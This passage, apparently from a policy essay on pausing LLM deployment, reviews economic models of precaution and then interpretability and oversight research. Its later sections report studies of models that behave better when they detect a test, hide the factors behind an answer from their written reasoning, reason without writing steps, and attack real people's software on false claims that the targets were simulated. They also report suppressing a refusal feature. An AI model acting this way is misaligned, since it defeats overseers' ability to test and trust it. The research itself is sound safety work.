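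The *precautionary principle* is the usual legal expression of the idea that governments should act on dangers before science has confirmed them. Under its weak form, which appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent threatened serious or irreversible damage. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) starts from this form. The weak form removes one argument against acting but doesn't require any particular action, and "cost-effective" leaves room to weigh what people would lose.

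In its strong form, the principle forbids a risky activity until its promoters have shown that it is safe. Sutcliffe's product recall and the NYU Stern Center's rule that no system should go out until "proven safe" both come close to this. But a halt is also a risky activity, so the strong form applies to it too. A government that took chatbots away could not prove that nobody would be harmed without them, such as a patient who would have asked one about a symptom and then gone to a doctor. Supporters therefore need a reason to treat the harms of use more severely than the harms of a halt, and the most natural one is irreversibility.

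Gollier and colleagues ask whether economics supports even the weak form of the precautionary principle. They compare two societies that face the same risk from the same substance, but only one expects to learn more about the risk later. Economics gives the principle some support if that society should use less of the substance now than the other.

The answer isn't obvious, because the prospect of knowledge pulls both ways. A society that expects to learn can adjust later, which makes the future look better and gives it less reason to make sacrifices today. But because it will adjust, it may end up heavily exposed after encouraging news, so its future is also more variable, and that is a reason to be careful now. In their model the harm depends on accumulated consumption, as with asbestos, and the effect of variability wins only if

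$$P \geq 2A, \qquad A = -\frac{v''}{v'}, \qquad P = -\frac{v'''}{v''}$$

where *v* is the benefit from consumption, *A* measures dislike of risk, and *P*, called prudence, measures how much people save when their future becomes less certain. For a widely used family of benefit functions, *A* is γ/*x* and *P* is (γ + 1)/*x* at consumption *x*, so the condition reduces to γ ≤ 1. Estimates of γ in the literature run from 0.1 to 100, which means that the condition may or may not hold for actual people.

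Irreversibility adds the option value that Arrow, Fisher and Henry found, which always favours caution. In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, better information lowers the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4 if society can reverse its exposure, and to less than 2 if it can't. With γ = 2, the two effects conflict, and better information can raise early consumption. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

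These results better describe harms that build up gradually, as they do when a worker breathes in asbestos. Examples include a student slowly losing the habit of writing, or a firm gradually letting go of the staff who could do without the model. The simple example with *q* better describes a harm from a single event, such as one wrong dose. In both cases, the expectation that scientists will know more later is not enough to justify either a halt or continued use.

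There is also the practical objection that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence and governments can misuse the precautionary principle for demagogy or protectionism, as Gollier and Treich note in *Precautionary principle*. An AI company that had already passed a safety review would have an interest in holding its rivals to a strict standard of proof.

### Gradual adoption, sector by sector

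Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) present the best-known economic model of slow AI adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, sectors that have not switched are unharmed, but some that have switched cannot switch back. Their example is secondary education, where it may be impossible to roll back ChatGPT even after it becomes clear that it harms learning.

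A planner should let sector *i* switch when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss:

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(\delta_i - \alpha)Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output from the new technology, where *Q* is the quality of the new (*N*) or old (*O*) technology and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right side, μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever happen, λ is its arrival rate if so, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back to the old technology. The bracket adds the old output the sector would lose for good to the damage δ it would suffer beyond its new output, both discounted at rate ρ and growing at rates *g*.

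As time passes without a disaster, μ, the believed probability that one is coming, falls and more sectors should switch, starting with those where the potential damage is smallest. Adoption starts slowly, then speeds up. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an initial belief of 20%, an expected wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming, damages of one to five times a sector's output, and a 50% chance that a sector gets stuck with the new technology. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

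A better technology can spread more slowly because the damage it does grows with its power. With a discount rate of 4%, raising the technology's growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% changes the factor 1/(ρ − *g*) from about 71 to 500, so lasting damage weighs seven times as much. The benefits of a technology that grows this fast also lie mostly in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses little of them. But the figure of 60 years is therefore very sensitive to the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, and nobody knows either rate well. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

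Learning is slow in this model too. By its formula, four years without a disaster lower the belief only from 20% to about 17%, and 20 years lower it to 8%. At that rate, society would have learned very little since ChatGPT's launch, even if nothing had gone wrong.

Unregulated companies switch to a new technology too early, because they don't bear all of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order. For example, spreading disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A uniform tax on use would slow everybody down but could not change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore propose a "regulatory sandbox", a rule that lets sectors with low potential damage choose freely and bars the others from using the technology until a set date. They prove that some rule of this form improves on no regulation whenever companies bear less than the full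 damage.

This is the strongest support that economic theory gives to a deployment moratorium, but it supports only a partial one. The moratorium would cover uses such as medical advice and critical infrastructure, but not limericks or email. It would end once the risk of disaster was low enough, which could happen even if no one had explained how the technology works.

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that their model leaves out risk aversion, and that they chose its parameters for illustration, with "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the true values. The model also leaves out measures that prevent misuse, which could make faster adoption the better policy. Their most important assumption is that society learns at the same rate whether everybody uses the technology or nobody does. They argue that people can often recognise potential misuses without widespread adoption, but accept that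 early use might help people learn, which they suggest could justify experiments in a few sectors.

### When people learn by using

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much hangs on that assumption. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls it "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. There are two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage *d*. If a share *x* of the economy adopts AI in the first period and AI is harmful, the regulator finds out with probability *x*. If nothing shows up, the belief in harm falls from μ to

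$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{\mu(1 - x)}{\mu(1 - x) + 1 - \mu}$$

Suppose first that the regulator can reverse adoption. Adopting AI everywhere at once then reveals the truth in time for the second period, and is worth *b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*, where δ is now the weight on the second period. This is worthwhile if μ is below (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*). (The January 2024 version has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff implies a plus.) With a benefit of 10, a damage of 50 per period and equal weight on both periods, the limit is one in three, compared with one in five without learning. A regulator who expects AI to do more harm than good in the first period may therefore want everyone to adopt it to find out.

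If adoption can't be reversed, the advice depends on how optimistic the regulator is. An optimist who would have adopted AI everywhere should hold back somewhat in case bad news arrives. A pessimist who would have adopted nothing may do better to allow a little adoption, because good news could justify more.

Gans also considers the case where all learning comes from laboratory research and none from public use. In that case, irreversible adoption should be delayed, as Acemoglu and Lensman found, at least for an optimist. But if adoption is reversible, the prospect of learning doesn't change how much AI people should use in the first period. Researchers can study the system while the public uses it, and the regulator can withdraw it if they find a problem. Supporters of a halt therefore need more than the argument that research can proceed without mass use. They also have to show that use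 would do lasting damage in the meantime, or that it is too harmful to allow on present evidence.

Gans's own assumption also seems too pessimistic about what a small trial can reveal about injuries to individual users. In the formula, if 1% of the economy adopts AI and nothing goes wrong, a 12% belief that AI is harmful falls only to 11.9%, so the trial is nearly useless. But 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users is about 12 million people. If each had one conversation and none came to serious harm, we could be 95% confident that the rate of serious injury was below one in four million. Adding another billion users would then reveal only very rare injuries.

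Other effects don't show up in a sample of any size, because they come from many people using the models at once. Gans mentions schools, where generative AI may at first make assessment harder and demotivate students, but may later give them new and more personal ways to learn. A short trial in one classroom would show only the bad effect. Leike's worry that one flaw could hit every firm using the same model is another example. A trial would give reassuring results, because the danger arises only after the firms have come to depend on the model.

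In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans argues that rules applied after harm occurs, above all liability for damage, work better in many situations than restrictions imposed beforehand. Liability works best when victims can identify which company harmed them and that company can afford to pay. It would do little for a student who learned less because they used a language model.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people learn about both from wider use and from the passage of time. The model assumes that use can never shrink, that the company gains more from success or loses less from failure than society does, and that the regulator doesn't know what the company knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best guarantee against the worst case comes from an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on use that the regulator raises as evidence comes in.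 It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. The cap could stay at zero for a while, which would amount to a moratorium, but only for as long as the evidence justified it. The proof doesn't give the same support to a six-month pause fixed in advance regardless of what anyone learns.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter was premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up taught people a great deal. That fairly describes what happened, but it is weak evidence about whether the letter was wise. In the worked example above, waiting is the better choice at a 12% risk, even though the government will later find that the chatbot was safe in 88 cases out of 100.

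### Growth against extinction

If the possible harm is the death of everyone, no later correction is possible. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much of that risk would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance per year of ending humanity. People should keep using it until

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

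where *g* is the growth rate, δ is here the yearly risk of extinction, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6. With these numbers *g*/δ is 10, so people should go on until they are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years' consumption.

How long that takes again depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If γ is 1, consumption has to rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, a rise of 57% is enough, so people should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/δ is only 5 and they should never start. Jones says the two risk figures are made up, so these results show how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions and can't serve as estimates.

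Longer lives raise the acceptable risk of extinction more than greater wealth does. With γ at 2, Jones finds that a one-off extinction risk of up to 4.9% is acceptable in return for 10% growth. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. That figure follows from treating a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, an assumption Jones acknowledges many people would reject.

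A γ of 2 makes people more cautious in Jones's model but can make them less cautious in that of Gollier and colleagues, because the two models address different questions. Jones asks whether more wealth is worth a risk of death, and it isn't for people whose benefit from extra wealth falls quickly. Gollier and colleagues ask whether people should cut back now if they expect to learn more later, which Jones's model doesn't cover. Jones doesn't model delay either, noting only that it may be best to wait while safety research can still lower the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension of the model, adds the option to pause. A coding error affected its first results, and with the corrected code of August 2025, some pause is best in certain cases.

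A pause of that kind is useful only if the research makes progress. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the last stretch before AI outperforms top experts and supposes that a regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI. To meet the cap, safety research would have to halve the risk about 5.8 times. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months if a laboratory devotes all its computing power to the research, so the work would take at least 17 months. The laboratory has 30 months before a rival could overtake it. The plan therefore fails if the research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

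Gan's model also separates the danger from an existing language model, which builds up month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A training pause removes only the second danger. A deployment moratorium would mainly reduce the first, but would not eliminate it, because the developer could still run the language model in-house. If both dangers are real, neither measure can replace the other.

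### Early ignorance and late correction

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, society could change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive, as with fossil fuels. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. *Radical Optionality* makes a similar argument about AI, which resembles the "evidence dilemma" of Bengio and colleagues. It adds that AI advances in months, while earlier technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to wide use.

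A moratorium deals with only half of the dilemma. It keeps LLMs easy to correct, because nobody comes to depend on them, but it may also delay the discovery of any harms that show up only in use. Collingridge preferred to keep technologies easy to correct while people use them. For LLMs, that could mean keeping risky models on servers where the developer can withdraw them, and requiring a hospital to show that it can work for a week without its chatbot. Gans's suggestion that governments fund alternative designs has a similar purpose, since a regulator who finds a fault in the dominant design can't do much if there is nothing to switch to.

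Economic theory doesn't settle whether to delay the use of LLMs in general, because the answer depends on how much of the harm would be irreversible by the time it was discovered and how much people can learn without mass use. Both vary by application. A medical chatbot on a company's servers is easy to withdraw, and a trial with consenting patients can reveal most of its errors, so a trial looks better than either a general release or a complete halt. The case for waiting is clearest before the weights of a powerful model are published, because a halt afterwards would achieve much less. Even then, waiting is justified only if tests before publication have a good chance of finding the danger.

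Schools are a harder case, since the effects take years to appear, depend on how teachers and classmates adapt, and may be difficult to reverse. A few districts could adopt the models first, and researchers could compare them with the districts that wait. The case for making everyone wait rests on *q*, the chance that research without mass use will produce an answer. That chance has to be estimated from what scientists have learned so far about the internal workings of these models.

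## How far laboratory work has explained these models

Researchers in *interpretability* try to explain a model's outputs by what happens inside it. Their work is easier than brain science in one respect, because they can record every number in a language model, run the same prompt a thousand times and alter any step. They have more difficulty working out what the numbers represent.

### Finding concepts and tracing an answer

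A model holds a list of numbers for each token, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Single units in the list respond to several unrelated concepts because models represent more concepts than they have units. Each concept has its own direction in the space rather than its own unit, an arrangement researchers call *superposition*. A sheet of paper has room for only two directions at right angles, but it could hold five concepts spread out like the spokes of a wheel, and they would rarely get mixed up if two were seldom active at once.

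To find the directions, researchers can train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites the model's list of numbers *x* as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where each *d* is a direction, *f* is how strongly that direction is present and *b* is a constant. The training penalises errors in the approximation and also penalises the use of many directions at once, so nearly all the *f*s are zero for any given token. Researchers call each direction a *feature* and label it by reading passages in which it is strong. One of the examples that Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, gives is a feature for "genres of music that express discontent".

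Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of the total. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

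Researchers have to trace how some features activate others, because a list of features doesn't explain how the model gets from a question to an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., March 2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly answers "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might just have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

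They first built a "replacement model", in which 30 million features stand in for the parts of the network that process each token. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, explains that these features learn to approximate the parts they replace. Because the approximation is imperfect, the researchers added a correction term for whatever it missed on this prompt, then calculated how much each feature contributed to every later one. They removed the weak links and grouped features with similar meanings. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", "capital" activates "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin". There was also a more direct path to the answer.

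The diagram describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

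That swap is strong evidence that the features represented the identity of the state. Breaking part of a model can change its output for many uninteresting reasons, but it's hard to see why else the model would name California's capital. Researchers can also use the method to discover that their expectations were wrong. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to write rhyming verse by improvising until the last word of the line, but found that it often selected candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the line.

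Anthropic's researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. Even their successful diagrams left out most of the computation, so they had not explained a quarter of the model. Nobody can interpret the correction terms in the diagrams. The method also takes as given the model's *attention*, the process that moves information between tokens, so it can show how the model used the word "Dallas" but not why it attended to that word. If parents' questions about paracetamol were as easy to trace as Anthropic's prompts, a company selling a medicines chatbot could partly explain about one in four of its answers.

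### What the laboratories now aim for

Amodei published his essay a month after the Dallas experiment. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan very likely to find a wide range of faults in a leading model, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. More cautiously, Amodei would "bet strongly" on a sophisticated and reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035.

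Amodei's evidence that the tool could work came partly from an exercise in which one team gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise doesn't show how often the tools would find a fault that nobody had planted. Amodei also runs a company that hopes to profit from selling explainable AI, so his forecast may be optimistic, though he used it to argue that the field was moving too slowly.

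In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" as its main approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a turn towards problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI, with progress measured by experiment. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that his thinking was influenced partly by Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

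Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. Jack Lindsey, first author of the Dallas study, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had historically aimed mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. Over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching bad behaviour that doesn't show in a model's text and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

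Two leading teams have put less effort into the kind of understanding that the strictest exit criterion demands, which is discouraging for anyone estimating *q*, the chance that a halt would produce an answer. But they haven't said that such understanding is impossible. Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency, since models already in use have misbehaved and someone has to investigate. A deployment moratorium would remove some of that pressure. If companies had to explain their products before reopening them, they would have a very large financial reason to return to the older programme, though less money to spend on it.

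Some researchers never gave up on the ambitious programme in interpretability. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the programme is still making progress, because researchers keep finding simpler circuits that match the model's real computation more rigorously. In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which challenges the usual view that individual neurons are too muddled to study directly. They found that neurons are mostly inactive, that each one's function can be described briefly, and that researchers can predict when it will fire. If that holds up across many models, it could make it less necessary to search for directions in the model's activations.

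The tools are also getting better. Anthropic's *Jacobian lens* reads out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers, before it has produced an answer. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in *Circuits Updates* an improved version that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, and released a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. They describe the result as preliminary. A better reading of the middle layers would help an inspector check whether a model represented "Texas" before answering "Austin", but it wouldn't explain everything the model did.

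### When a model holds the right information and gives the wrong answer

Researchers can't always use the relevant information they find inside a model to correct its output. In *Interpretability without Actionability*, Basu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 short descriptions of patients, 144 of which contained a hazard that needed urgent attention. A simple statistical test on the internal numbers of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with a score of 98.2%, but the model's answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards.

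The size of the gap is a little misleading, because the first figure is the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous case ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, while the second is the share of hazards that the model reported. But the basic finding doesn't depend on the size of the gap, since the model missed more than half of the hazards even though the information was present internally. Basu and colleagues tried four ways of using this information to correct the answers. The best fixed only about a quarter of the missed hazards, and adjusting sparse autoencoder features fixed none.

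*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model's text express a chosen concept, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every method that altered the model's internals, and sparse autoencoders did poorly. So a developer who wants a more careful chatbot may do better to write "be careful" in the prompt than to look for a carefulness feature. The features may still be real, but the ability to control a model is poor evidence that anyone understands it, because people were controlling LLMs with prompts before they could find any features in them.

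In a more encouraging case from Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, put 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to an interaction in the model's attention between features for detecting harm and features for refusing, which stopped the model from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back up to 93%.

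In this case, researchers found a cause and largely reversed the effect, though the result is preliminary and covers one narrow behaviour. It also shows that control can be dangerous, because they restored the model's willingness to give correct answers to people who had announced bad intentions. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could try the same thing.

For the medicines chatbot, the failure to correct answers may matter less than it seems. A company that can detect a hazard inside the model could use the detector to trigger an alarm and send the parent to a pharmacist, without having to correct the model's answer. That would help to limit the harm without giving a causal account of the model, but it would work only for hazards that someone had anticipated and trained the detector on.

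### Why tests of behaviour are not enough

Explanations of models' internals are still very incomplete, and most safety evidence today comes instead from *behavioural testing*, which judges a model by its outputs on chosen tasks. According to *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), AI policies often tie restrictions on deployment to a model's benchmark results. But models can often distinguish benchmarks from real use.

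Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which was which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked a test as more likely to be a test than a real conversation about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models seem to suspect tests very readily. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

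Test results become misleading when a model can tell tests from real conversations and acts on the difference. The 96% figure alone doesn't show that tests are useless, because a model that suspected a test in every conversation, including real ones, would behave the same way in both, and the results would carry over. Anthropic has published some evidence from inside its models on whether they act on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, interpretability tools linked an internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

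A small experiment suggests that a newer model can respond more strongly to being told it is in a test. In November 2026, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut and reported the results in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and covers one rather artificial task, and peralice calls it tentative. If the pattern is general, though, a safety test that a model recognises could understate how often the model cheats by a factor of about five.

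Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described an effect in the same direction a year earlier. According to the summary of *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. The rate of awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models given more training by trial and error.

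A deployment moratorium would make this problem harder in one respect. If every remaining use were research, a model that classified its situation as a test would usually be correct, and nobody could compare its behaviour with ordinary use. Trials with real patients or real office work would provide some of the missing comparison, which is a further reason for a halt to allow them.

Testers can also check the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer, either by reading it themselves or by having another program look for signs of trouble. But this reasoning can omit what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7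 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, an inspector would have read a plausible argument for the answer without learning that a hint had influenced it.

Models can also write down bad reasons for their actions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people's software. The model frequently wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

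Newer models need to write down less of their reasoning. AISI measured this with mathematics problems, rated by how long a strong competition student would take to solve them. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing down any steps, while earlier models reached only about 6 minutes. Lindsey also reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. *where we are on evaluation awareness* mentions a case in which a Mythos model behaved as if it were being tested, but its written reasoning showed no sign of this.

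The technical report behind AISI's findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected. In a personal comment, Taylor judged the current state of oversight "Not great, not terrible", since people can usually catch AIs that deliberately misbehave and can usually find hidden goals that testers have planted, at least when the model is aware of them. But Taylor thought today's conditions may be unusually easy for oversight.

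Outside testers have responded by asking for access to models' internals. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without it, governments and independent evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control. Interpretability is therefore partly a way to make behavioural tests more reliable, and this doesn't require explaining the whole model. A tester who wants to know whether a model represents its situation as a possible test needs to find only that one concept, and can then suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse.

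### Is full understanding impossible in principle?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that no amount of research would fully explain LLMs. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues by contradiction. If an LLM could be fully explained, a set of human-readable rules would describe what it does on every input. Those rules would be equivalent to an *expert system*, a type of program popular in the 1980s, for which engineers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than LLMs, so Cheng concludes that no such rules can exist and that whatever makes LLMs better than expert systems can't be explained.

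The argument's weak step is its comparison with expert systems. Their failure shows that the rules people wrote down from interviews were not good enough, not that no set of rules could be. An LLM running on a computer is itself a finite set of exact instructions, so at least one set of rules is as capable as an LLM. Cheng would answer that nobody can read billions of instructions. That is true, but it makes the argument depend on how much a person can read rather than on a logical barrier. Cheng also holds that rules are discrete while LLMs are continuous systems in which everything affects everything else. But computers store weights with a limited number of digits, and the Dallas experiment shows that at least some of the influences can be separated.

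Cheng argues that AI can't help explain these models because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a sufficiently complex system can't fully describe itself. But the theorem is about which statements of arithmetic a formal system can prove, and it doesn't stop one program from analysing another. Cheng also objects that if a larger AI explained a smaller one, somebody would still have to explain the larger one. That would be necessary only if people had no way to test the larger AI's explanation. They could test it as Lindsey and colleagues tested theirs, by changing a step in the smaller model's computation and checking whether the model gives the predicted answer.

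Cheng cites a more solid result, a theorem that any explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong on some inputs. This rules out a short, perfect theory of an LLM, but not a short theory that is wrong only rarely or only where errors don't matter. For example, an explanation of a medicines chatbot could acceptably fail on requests for limericks. But it is hard to know where an explanation fails. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible prompts of only 20 tokens, so nobody can check them all.

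Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, similarly concludes from the philosophy of language that the hope of complete explanation is in vain and that people will have to make do with partial interpretations. Willard Van Orman Quine imagined a linguist who sees a speaker of an unknown language point at a rabbit and say "gavagai". The word might mean the rabbit, its ears or its posture, and the linguist can't tell which from the pointing alone. Demichelis compares this to an image classifier that learned to label snowy pictures "wolf" because all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. He also draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that no rule fixes how to apply a word outside its use.

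This is a fair warning about how researchers label features. A feature that is strong in passages about Texas might stand for the state, for cowboys or for something with no English name, and reading more passages may never show which. But researchers can change a model's features directly, roughly as if Quine's linguist could replace the rabbit in the speaker's head. A swap that changes the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" rules out many of the rival meanings, though not all. An explanation that leaves some ambiguity can still be good enough to predict the next answer. Demichelis himself says that a map as detailed as the territory would be useless, and an inspector likewise wants one that shows where the dangers are.

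Jonas and Kording (2017) gave a more practical reason for doubt in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, while it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and studied it with standard methods from neuroscience. When they disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, they found some that stopped only one of the games from starting. A careless researcher might have called one of these a *Donkey Kong* transistor, but each performs a simple operation that the other games happened not to need in the same way. The methods found real patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information, even though Jonas and Kording had complete access to it.

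Engineers understood this chip because they had designed it, so some people are wrong to take the study's result as a sign that complex machines can't be understood. The study shows that methods can fail even when an explanation exists and the data are complete. It also suggests a way to check interpretability tools, by trying them on systems whose workings are already known. An exit criterion that accepted any diagram in which removing a feature changed the answer would accept the equivalent of the *Donkey Kong* transistor. The criterion should require successful predictions of new answers, as in the California swap.

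These arguments weaken the case for requiring a complete account of the models before lifting a halt, since if Cheng or Demichelis is right, such a halt would never end. They do not prove that useful understanding is out of reach, and Cheng agrees that local explanations have scientific and safety value.

### A condition that researchers could meet

The criterion for ending a halt would have to name a specific model. Claude 3.5 Haiku was five months old when Anthropic published its partial account of how the model works, and the company has since released several generations of stronger models. Training would continue during a halt, so researchers might explain one model and then find that companies wanted permission to release another. Supporters could avoid this by tying the criterion to the version a company wants to sell and having researchers study only that version. The company would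 then have to decide whether switching to a newer model was worth restarting the research, although tools developed on the old model would probably work on the new one.

For the medicines chatbot, a regulator could set a test modelled on the Dallas experiment. The company would state in advance which features represent the child's weight and the strength of the syrup, and predict the dose the model will give when the regulator changes either one inside the model. The regulator would choose the questions, so that the company couldn't present only its successes. Judging by the 2025 results, a company would probably fail, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of their prompts and didn't claim to have found every path to the answer. But researchers could measure progress against this test from year to year, which they couldn't do with a demand that somebody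 "understand" the model.

Amodei's "MRI" suggests another criterion. A regulator could have one team plant faults in copies of a model, then ask independent auditors to find them. If the team planted 59 faults and the auditors found them all, we could be 95% confident that they would find more than 95% of faults of that kind. This result might not apply to faults that arise by accident in training, which may be harder to detect than planted ones, and Taylor's reassurance about hidden goals covers only goals the model is aware of. The regulator would therefore need to keep adding new kinds of fault, including ones that earlier auditors had missed.

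Such audits are possible now, but nobody knows what pass mark would show that a product is safe. Amodei opposed a legal requirement for these scans in 2025 because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". If his bet is right, a reliable scan will arrive between three and a half and eight and a half years from now. The later date seems more plausible, because research has since turned towards shorter-term work and models have become better at reasoning without writing anything down. There is no credible date for a complete causal account of a leading model.

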